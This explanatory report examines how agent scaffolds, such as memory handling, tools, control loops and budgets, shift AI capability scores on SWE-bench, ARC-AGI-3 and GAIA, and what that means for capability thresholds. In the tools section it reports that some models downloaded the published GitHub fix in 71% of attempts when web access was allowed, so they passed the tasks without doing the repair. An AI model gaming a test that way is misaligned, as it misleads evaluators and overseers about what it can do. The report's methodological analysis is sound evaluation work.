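# How scaffolds affect AI capability evaluations and capability thresholds

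## How an AI agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it act. The model is a trained network with fixed weights that turns input text into output text. By itself, it cannot open a file or recall an earlier request. The program, called a scaffold or harness, builds the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, records the work and ends the run. An evaluator tests the model and scaffold together by giving them a set of tasks, checking each result and reporting the share solved.

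Readers usually take that share as a fact about the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes coding agents as "commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems". It concludes from a review of research and engineering records that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. A short run shows how this can happen.

### One run of a small repair

*How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, gives an example that begins with a user's one-line request to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts.

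The model never receives the user's request alone. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, adds to it: standing instructions, some written by OpenAI for one particular model; a definition of each tool the model may request, such as a shell command or a web search; a note on which folders the model may change and whether it may use the network; and the name of the current folder. In the simplest case, the user's request is the last item the model receives and the only one the user wrote. A different scaffold would send the same model a different text for the same request.

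The model then produces its first output, a request to run the project's tests, which it cannot run itself. The scaffold checks the request against its permission rules, runs the command and adds the result, three failing tests, to the input for the next call. The model chose the command, but the scaffold determined whether a shell was available, whether the command could run without a person's approval, and how much of the output the model would receive.

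The scaffold also determines what happens after an error. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a minimal scaffold that handles a badly formatted request or a command that takes too long by adding the error message to the conversation and continuing the loop. A stricter scaffold could end the run instead, and the scorer would then count a formatting error as a failure to repair software.

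In the second turn the model requests the contents of two files. In the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth output is a closing sentence with no request, which the scaffold treats as the end of the run. Developers can also cap the number of turns. Anthropic points out that a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped this run before the edit. The file would still be broken, even though the model and the task were the same.

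Four turns fit easily in a model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at one step. Long runs can fill the window, because the history grows with every call and, as Bolin notes, an agent may make hundreds of tool requests in response to a single message. Once the input passes a set number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic's scaffold summarises older history when the window is nearly full and keeps the latest exchanges, but Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The scaffold's settings determine when text is cut and what is kept. Where the scaffold asks a model to write the summary, as early versions of Codex did, the quality of what remains depends on both the model and the scaffold.

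A run that hits a limit may still be graded. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research organisation runs a well-known set of code-repair tasks, gives limits of 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million tokens read from a cache. On the first turn past either limit, the scaffold submits the code as it stands. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as endless loops. With a much tighter limit, the scaffold would regularly submit unfinished repairs for scoring.

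### The scaffold and the rest of the test

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, count the prompts, the tools and the control logic as scaffold. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of the field, write an agent as a pair,

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle,$$

with M for the model and H for the harness. They divide H into six: what the model observes, what enters its context, how the loop advances, how output turns into action, what the system stores, and how it checks and restrains the work. In their scheme prompts fall under context and budgets under checking. For the study of test scores it is handier to set those two apart.

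| Part of the scaffold | What it settles | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions around the task | Epoch AI tells the model its token budget and forbids changes to the tests |
| Tools | The actions that the model can request | A shell, a file editor and a patch tool, in the same test |
| Memory and context handling | Which earlier text the model still sees | A summary replaces older history, as Anthropic describes |
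| Control loop | The order of calls and the signal to stop | One action, then its output, then the next action |
| Checking and retries | What happens after an error | The error message goes back to the model, as Gulati describes |
| Budget | The limit on turns, tokens, time or money | 2 million uncached tokens at Epoch AI |

Some parts of a test are outside the scaffold, and the first is the task set. SWE-bench Verified has 500 repair tasks from 12 Python projects, and human annotators checked that each was clear and solvable. Epoch AI runs 484 of the tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. For each task, the agent receives a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the fix.

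The scorer marks the result as a pass or a fail. According to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, it runs one group of tests that the fault had broken, which must now pass, and another group that worked before, which must still pass. The agent's own claim of success does not count. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. SWE-bench's scoring program takes three fields: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch (the proposed change to the code). It has no field for the scaffold, so the submitted file does not record the scaffold unless someone writes it into the model's name.

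The infrastructure can also change a score, even when the model and scaffold stay the same. It includes the machines, the sealed-off environment in which the code runs, and the service that hosts the model. When Epoch AI sent the same science questions to the same open models through different hosting companies, each model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts returned errors or cut-off answers, and Epoch AI counted errors as failures.

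The term "harness" can be confusing. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out tasks and grades them, and "agent harness" for the scaffold. The code often keeps the two separate. In the version of *SWE-bench Verified* that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, the agent program, the scorer, the number of attempts and the type of sandbox are separate settings, so an evaluator can change one without changing the others.

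### Success rates, noise and the logit

An agent that solves 172 of 500 tasks has a success rate of 34.4%, but that rate will probably change if the same test is repeated. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much it changes. The study combined three open models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 tasks, for 60,000 task runs in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4%, with scores from 31.6% to 37.0%.

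The standard deviation of that agent's score was 1.5 points. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, it would be √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or about 2.1 points. The actual value is lower because an agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and such tasks add little noise. The difference between two single runs has a larger standard deviation, about 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points here. If one such agent outscores another by three points on one run each, that is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

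Results can still vary between runs when evaluators set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests also vary. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that develop web applications, two first attempts with the same model at temperature zero had different results on 113 of 980 tasks.

The better remedy is several attempts per task, and then the evaluator needs a counting rule. The average over all attempts is pass@1. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k. An agent with a 75% chance at each attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in three and a 42% chance of three successes. Suppose that an evaluator has made *m* attempts at one task and that *c* of them succeeded. The probability that *k* attempts, drawn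 at random from the *m*, are all failures is

$$q = \frac{(m-c)(m-c-1)\cdots(m-c-k+1)}{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)},$$

and the estimate of pass@k is the average of 1 − *q* over all the tasks. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report 52.9% for at least one success in five and 15.5% for five out of five. One agent can thus truthfully carry a score of 15.5%, 34.4% or 52.9%.

An evaluator cannot learn how an agent would do on other tasks by running it more times on the same 500. The uncertainty about other tasks depends on how many tasks are in the test and how much they differ in difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, has applied statistical models to 22 language models and three benchmarks to estimate how difficult the questions are and how accurate the language models would be on other questions.

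Percentage points also have a drawback for comparing gains, because an agent at 50% can gain up to 50 more points while an agent at 95% can gain only five. Many statistical models therefore use the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the success rate. At 50% the odds are even, so the logit is 0. At 73% the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the logit is about 1. Logits of 2 and 3 correspond to success rates of about 88% and 95%. Suppose a new scaffold lifts a weak model from 50% to 73% and a strong one from 88% to 95%. The weak model gains about three times as many percentage points, but both models gain about one logit.

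### Long tasks and capability thresholds

Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent often differ within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small differences grow into different approaches to the same repair. This matters most for long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps of action, observation and correction. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and no error can be undone, the agent completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Real agents detect and undo mistakes, and the scaffold affects how often they do so, because it controls which errors reach the model and how many further attempts the budget allows.

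In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, results varied most between runs on complex tasks that span several applications. Compaction of the agent's history may add more variation. Bjarnason and colleagues used two scaffolds that kept the full history, so their figures don't include any variation from compaction. Some evaluators summarise performance on long tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

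Developers and regulators also use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards can delay a release, exclude customers or require expensive security, while a score that is too low can leave a dangerous model without them.

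In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits of its repair test and reran key models, whose scores rose significantly. The upgrade did not change the models' weights, and because three parts of the test changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the rise alone how much each contributed. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed to have improved, but had happened to avoid a defect in the harness because it limited the number of rows in its database queries. After an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. This is one anecdote from a software vendor's blog, but anyone who compares two scores has to work out whether the difference comes from the model, the scaffold, another part of the test or chance.

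## Memory between steps and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A model cannot recall its earlier calls, so what the agent learned ten steps ago can affect the next step only if the scaffold includes some trace of it in the new input. An agent's memory therefore depends largely on the scaffold's design, and the same model can get very different scores under different designs. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other, and the setups differed mainly in what the scaffold carried from one step to the next.

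### What a scaffold can carry forward

The simplest design sends the whole transcript with every call: the task, each action and each result. The model loses no information until the transcript fills the context window, when the scaffold must either end the run or cut something. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) studied a coding scaffold whose plain setting ends the run at that point, even if the repair is unfinished. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 instead dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In a game that the player must learn by trial, the oldest messages record what each button did, so an agent without them has to press the buttons again or guess. OpenAI adds that a model can do slightly worse when its context window is fuller, so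 a long transcript may hurt performance even before the scaffold cuts it.

A transcript of actions and results also leaves out the reasons for the actions. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply or tool request, and the developer who runs the scaffold may never receive that text. The provider can store it out of view and feed it back at the next call, but only if the scaffold requests this, which in OpenAI's newer programming interface means passing along the identifier of the previous response. Otherwise the next call includes a record that the agent pressed a button and a block turned, but not the guess that the press was meant to test. OpenAI examined attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, made without its previous reasoning. Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress because it had to work out the game again at every step.

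Notes are a more portable substitute. The scaffold prompts the model to write notes and includes them in later inputs, which works with any provider's model. Anything the model leaves out of its notes is lost, and a mistaken note stays in the input along with the good ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how a mistaken belief can outlast the situation that produced it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus now took the rule to be that it should click each target to fill it, a mistake that a better memory would also have preserved, and the run never recovered.

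Compaction keeps the lessons of early steps in a summary but drops their detail. An agent that has lost the exact position of an object has to look it up again, and one that has lost an early instruction may act against it. Using a model to write the summary also takes an extra call. Lewis's scaffold avoids that call by cutting old tool output according to a fixed rule, regardless of which lines matter.

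### What the games ask and how ARC Prize scores them

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and comes without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal by playing. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unfamiliar environments, explains that successive levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles, so a rule discovered on the first level is needed on later ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps the other 55 private for a competition.

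The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For a level *l* that the agent completes, with a human baseline of *h* actions and an agent count of *a*, the level's score is

$$s_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the benchmark score is an average over games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, takes its baseline from the upper median of first-time human players. It gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an agent 100, for which the agent gets 1%. The scale may have shifted a little since the start, because The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, written at the launch in March 2026, gives the baseline as the second-best of ten players and the cap as 100%.

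Only actions that change the game count, so an agent can think for as long as its budget allows without losing points. It does lose points when it repeats an experiment. Because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions, an agent that needs twice the baseline number scores 25% for the level. An agent that finished every level of every game with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Some of the 37.3 points missing from a score of 62.7% may therefore come from levels that the agent solved inefficiently rather than from levels it failed.

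ARC Prize reported early scores close to zero, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect central to the puzzle but kept changing its mind about what kind of game it was playing, guessing Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize attributed this to the model's inability to compress its observations into a theory. But an agent whose scaffold discards its reasoning after each action might behave similarly. OpenAI, which credits ARC Prize's analysis as its starting point, later tested that possibility with GPT-5.6 Sol.

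### GPT-5.6 Sol on two task sets

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test in July 2026. OpenAI examined the attempts and found that the harness discarded all private reasoning after each action and cut the oldest messages as the history grew. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes that went with them. OpenAI then reran the games through its own interface, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of cutting old messages, and Sol scored 38.3%.

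ARC Prize obtained GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score on its semi-private games, while OpenAI obtained the 38.3% score on the public ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two as if only the harness had changed. The official harness gave Sol 13.3% on the public games, so the fair comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%, a factor of 2.9 rather than 4.9. With the new settings, Sol also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

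Under the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. This is unexpected, because ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in its testing policy and expects lower scores on them. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Sol may also have encountered the public games, or discussions of them, in its training data. Whatever the cause, comparing two scores from different task sets can't isolate the effect of a memory setting.

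OpenAI, which has an interest in a higher score, changed both settings together and published no score for either alone, so it is unclear how much Sol gained from its retained reasoning and how much from the summaries. A larger window probably doesn't explain the gain. OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens and the official harness's was 175,000 characters, but nearly all the text is grids, in which a character is about one token.

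### GPT-6 Astra under two setups

ARC Prize compared the two harnesses on Astra, using the semi-private games for both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every provider, that lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness relies on features the provider designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations. ARC Prize varied the reasoning effort for each harness, which sets how much private reasoning the model does before it acts.

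| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score rises by 24 points from medium to max reasoning effort. With the adapter, it stays between 98.4% and 99.9% and does not rise steadily with effort. These are single runs, so the 1.3-point difference between high and max is probably noise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at max effort.

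If the agent has only its notes and a record of moves, it must rebuild its picture of the game before every action, and a model that thinks longer can rebuild more of it. The agent has less to rebuild if its earlier reasoning stays in the input. This explanation agrees with what OpenAI saw in Sol's attempts, but more effort can hardly raise a score that is already close to 100%. Costs have no such limit, so they are more informative, and effort does seem to affect them less once the scaffold keeps the reasoning. They fall as effort rises, because Astra needs fewer actions and thus fewer calls, but from medium to max effort they fall 46% with the Standard harness and only 10% with the adapter.

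The adapter also helped in games that Astra could solve without it. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses, and TNW reports that in these the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. ARC Prize's statement that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels must also refer to the adapter runs, because an agent that efficient would score far above 62.7%.

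Astra did much better than Sol with notes alone, scoring 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games under the Standard harness. Sol had also been prompted to write notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation reworded its default prompt to ask for them when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, at a time when the record was still 1.5%. Astra may have written better notes. ARC Prize observed that it turned each game into a short set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the state of play. A model that can describe a game in a few lines loses less when only a few lines are kept. How much a poor memory setting lowers a score therefore also depends on the model, so evaluators cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

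Several versions of these figures are in circulation. TNW, citing *Fortune*'s comparison of archived copies, reports that OpenAI changed five metrics in its launch post after publication. There is no sign that ARC Prize revised its own table. The ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to the press and 99.99% in the live post. The draft figure equals ARC Prize's adapter score at max effort, and the later figure is close to its adapter score at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from one run to the other. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but it is 62.7% in the foundation's table.

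The foundation's own summary can also mislead readers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column, without noting that the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. By November 2026 the same column had 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Readers cannot tell from the list alone how much of the rise since July came from better models and how much from better memory. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, if the tester reports them with their cost, but whether scores under different settings can be ranked fairly is a separate dispute.

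### A notes tool that made long tasks worse

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found in *Beyond pass@1* that more memory is not always better, though the ARC-AGI-3 results might suggest that it is. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, ran each task three times under each of two scaffolds, and obtained 23,392 completed runs. In the plain scaffold, the model reasons, acts and reads the result, with the conversation history in every input. The memory scaffold adds a tool for saving notes and inserts all the saved notes into the model's standing instructions at every turn. For the half of the tasks that would take a person at least 30 minutes, the researchers compared the share of subtasks that the agents completed, weighted by importance.

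None of the ten models gained from the notes. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, Mistral Small 3.2 from 0.71 to 0.58, Qwen3 30B from 0.36 to 0.28 and Mistral Nemo from 0.26 to 0.20. The other six lost 0.03 or less. The paper counts six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but it treats a loss of 0.03 as neutral for DeepSeek V3 and as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B, and it gives no confidence intervals for these differences. It would be equally reasonable to count four as harmed and six as about the same. Mistral Nemo gained 0.05 from the same tool in an earlier trial on 19 tasks, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, the lack of any gain across ten models is fair evidence that this tool did not help on long tasks.

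Khanal and colleagues attribute the harm to the overhead of keeping notes. Each saved note uses up one of a limited number of steps, which the paper gives as 50 in one place and 70 in another. The notes are then included in every later input, and each run was limited to 120,000 input tokens. Short tasks produce few notes and little overhead, and in the earlier part of the study two Llama models had even gained slightly from the notes. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, for example by giving the memory scaffold extra steps. It also does not fit well with one of the results. The paper reports that the harm was concentrated in models of middling ability, but Kimi K2.5, which lost the most, is one of its three strongest models on long tasks.

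The study tested only one memory design, and only on open models. It did not test retained reasoning or compaction. Its claim that memory scaffolds "universally hurt" on long tasks is therefore broader than its evidence supports.

### Shortening old tool results

Lewis tested the opposite approach with Yuj, a scaffold that shows the model less of its history. Yuj keeps a complete record of the run but can send the model a shortened version on each call. In the plain (control) setting, the model received the full conversation, and the run ended when the conversation no longer fitted the context window. In the treated setting, Yuj began to shorten old tool results once the input reached half the window. It left the task, the model's own replies and the newest four results whole. It kept only the beginning and end of older results, with a lower length limit the older the result was. In one saved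 run, it cut a 26,684-character result to 512 characters.

The same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, run with the open model Qwen3.6 at three window sizes, show when this helps.

| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved, full transcript | Tasks solved, treated setting |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The treated setting solved 29 more tasks in the tight window. It made no difference in the wide one, where fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit. The middle result favors the treatment but could be chance (p = 0.06). The pattern was similar on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. Out of 316 tasks, the treated setting solved 72 in a tight window, compared with 31 for the untreated setting, and 99 in a wide window, compared with 101. Three other models, tested in the tight window with the same settings, 
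solved between 9 and 31 more of the 169 tasks with the treatment.

Much of the gain came from runs that could continue for longer. In the tight window, the control used 3,280 model turns over the 169 tasks and the treated setting used 6,517, because control runs often hit the limit while treated runs were still working. On every benchmark in the study, agents in the treated setting could read more than twice as much before half of the runs filled their window without making an edit. Shortening only partly made up for a small window. With the full transcript, agents solved 102 tasks in the wide window and 43 in the tight one, and shortening recovered 29 of the 59 lost. Lewis ran the three window sizes one after another, so other changes between the campaigns may have affected that comparison.

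Besides the shortening rule, the treated setting included a detector that looked for repeated failures and for long reading without an edit, then sent the model a message to change its approach. Other rules corrected or blocked a few predictable bad commands. Lewis measured the package as a whole, so the shortening rule's contribution is unknown. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, the treated setting repaired more of the failing tests even in the wide window, 31% against 24%, though it completed no more tasks. Few runs were short of room in that window, so the detector or the command rules may explain the difference. However, Lewis also compared an earlier version of the treatment with a later control, which could have affected the result.

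Lewis built the scaffold, tuned it on tasks from the same benchmark families as the test tasks, and ran each task once per setting. The control is also severe because it stops when the history is full, while many scaffolds would compact the history and continue. The results support shortening the history over stopping, but the study didn't test compaction with model-written summaries, so it doesn't show whether shortening is better than that.

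### Why some memory helps and some hurts

A likely explanation for these mixed results is that memory helps when it supplies something the agent needs for its next step and could not easily get another way. In ARC-AGI-3, the discarded reasoning held the agent's theory of the game. No file contains that theory, so an agent that loses it must work it out again or use scored actions to repeat old experiments. In code repair, most of what Lewis's scaffold removed was old output that the agent could get back by reopening a file or rerunning a test. Removing it did little harm and freed room that the run needed. The agents of Khanal and colleagues already had the conversation history in every input, so their notes mostly repeated it and used extra steps and tokens.

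None of these studies tested that explanation directly. One test would be to run the notes tool in a scaffold that drops old history, so that the notes are the only record of early work. If the explanation is right, the notes should start to help. ARC Prize's Standard harness is close to this setup, but ARC Prize has not published a version without notes for comparison.

Training probably also matters. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and with long conversations summarised, and that ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. Retained reasoning and compaction therefore matched the conditions Astra and Sol were trained in. The models that Khanal and colleagues tested may not have been trained with that notes tool, and a model without such training can save too much or fail to use what it has saved. If so, a memory design can help one developer's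 models without helping another's.

Agents can also store their full history in an external log and retrieve only the relevant parts for the model. Strands Agents, a supplier of agent software, describes this design and cites research in which it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds, one of them *Schema*, at similar scores. The company uses the method in its own product, so independent tests would be needed to confirm its account.

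An evaluator who suspects that memory has lowered a score can check the run logs for signs of this. Lewis recorded how many control runs filled their context window, which shows whether space was short. Another sign is an agent repeating actions after the scaffold has removed their results. Private reasoning is harder to check because the evaluator may never see its text. The surest test for its effect is to run the same tasks with the reasoning kept and with it discarded, as ARC Prize did with Astra.

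## Tools, control loops and budgets

A scaffold also supplies the model's tools, determines the order of its calls and sets its budget. Researchers usually compare whole scaffolds rather than changing one part at a time, so the evidence about each part is uneven.

### Tools and what they return

Some coding scaffolds offer a single tool, such as the bash shell in the open-source mini-SWE-agent, which lets the model run any command. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran four models in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on up to 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over the models, success rates in the two scaffolds differed by 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

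Those scaffolds also differ in their prompts and memory, so Liu and Han ran a cleaner test inside Claude Code. They removed the file-editing tools in one run and the shell in another. Both times, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45 hard repairs. A test of 45 tasks can easily miss a loss of several points, but it would have shown a very large drop.

An agent can do many of the same things with file tools or a shell, which probably explains why removing either made so little difference. Web access is harder to replace. When Liu and Han first allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network, because copying the fix shows little about an agent's ability to repair software.

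Extra tools add input tokens even when the model never uses them, because the scaffold sends their definitions with every model call. The system prompt and tool definitions together take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 100 calls, these alone add up to 1.66 million input tokens in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent. The definitions also take up room in the context window, and each further tool gives the model another choice and another format it can get wrong. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which capable models did as well with bash alone, at lower cost.

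It is less clear that fewer tools raise scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, scored 4.7 percentage points higher on the 445 tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode (90% interval 1.6 to 7.8). But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two OpenCode runs, and only 21 and 20 in two mini-SWE-agent runs. A short tool list doesn't always save tokens either. An earlier DeepSeek model took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent even though that scaffold has the shortest prompt.

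The format of a tool's output can also affect how an agent carries out a task. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, with the same model. Between two releases a day apart, the developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold formats tool output. The agent then used 52% more tokens per task and made 10.6 tool calls per task instead of 7.3, but it solved 26% of the tasks with either release.

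An error message helps only if it reaches the model in a form the model can act on. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) records a case where this did not happen. Claude models requested web pages whose addresses compaction had removed from the conversation, and Anthropic's service returned a new error code. A model that received this message could have searched for the address again, but Anthropic's own client library did not recognise the code, the service rejected the next request as malformed, and the run ended. Starace patched the library, but 314 attempts still ended on this error. This was an accident rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show how much the wording of a readable message matters.

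### Three control loops

Control loops vary widely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of 13 coding scaffolds, contrasts a simple loop, which retries after failed tests, with a search through a tree of candidate patches. Starace compared three designs that are not specific to coding.

In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model works in a single conversation, as in the repair of auth.ts. At each call, it reads the task and everything that has happened so far, reasons about the next step and requests an action. This repeats until it submits an answer. The model can plan, but no separate step requires it to, and nobody checks the answer before it becomes final.

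Planner-actor-rater divides the work among three roles that share a record of the run. The planner, which has no tools, reads the question and any earlier turns and writes a short list of next steps. The actor uses tools to follow the list and submits an answer. The rater then judges whether the answer is correct and in the required format. If the rater accepts the answer, the run ends. Otherwise, the rater gives a reason, and the planner revises the list based on that reason and what the actor has already tried. The rater has no answer key, so it can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

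In plan-then-execute, the model first writes a detailed plan without using any tools and restates the required answer format. The scaffold then starts a fresh prompt containing the plan, and the same model uses tools to carry it out and answer the question. The planner has no second turn, so it cannot revise the plan based on the results of actions. If the plan gives the wrong place to find a figure, the executor has to detect the error and depart from the plan.

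| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plan | None | Revised after each rejection | Written once, before any action |
| Check on the answer | None | The rater | None |
| Tools in Starace's test | Shell, Python, web browser | Shell, Python, web search, text editor | Shell, Python, web search, text editor |

### The GAIA comparison

GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, which have to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, and preregistered the study by publishing its predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from most to least capable), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model was to attempt each question three times with each of the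 three loops, for a planned total of 6,255 attempts, of which 5,907 ran to completion.

The unreadable error code ended 314 of the 348 incomplete attempts. All 314 were by Claude models in planner-actor-rater or plan-then-execute, the two loops that used web search. Starace therefore analysed both a primary slice, which includes every planned attempt and counts the incomplete ones as wrong, and a robust slice, which leaves out those 314. The table gives Level 2 success rates on the robust slice, then the percentage-point gap between the best and worst loop on each slice.

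| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Gap, robust | Gap, primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

Opus has the largest gap in the study, 28 points on the robust slice, but only 14 on the primary slice. The error ended 43 of its 258 planner-actor-rater attempts at Level 2 and none of its ReAct attempts. The primary slice counts those 43 as failures, which lowers the score of the better loop, so 14 points is probably too small. The robust slice leaves them out, and 28 points may be too large. The error arose after compaction had removed earlier web addresses, which happens in long runs. Long runs are probably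 more common on hard questions, so leaving out the 43 attempts would give planner-actor-rater an easier set of questions than ReAct had. If those attempts had succeeded half as often as the others, the gap would be about 21 points.

Starace predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model at Level 1, and Haiku's gap there was 23 points on the primary slice. Starace's more important prediction was that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The robust figures for the Claude family at Level 1 fit this prediction, with the gap falling from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, was the most sensitive. Different baselines don't explain this, because Opus's gap is also larger than Haiku's in logits, about 1.4 against 1.2.

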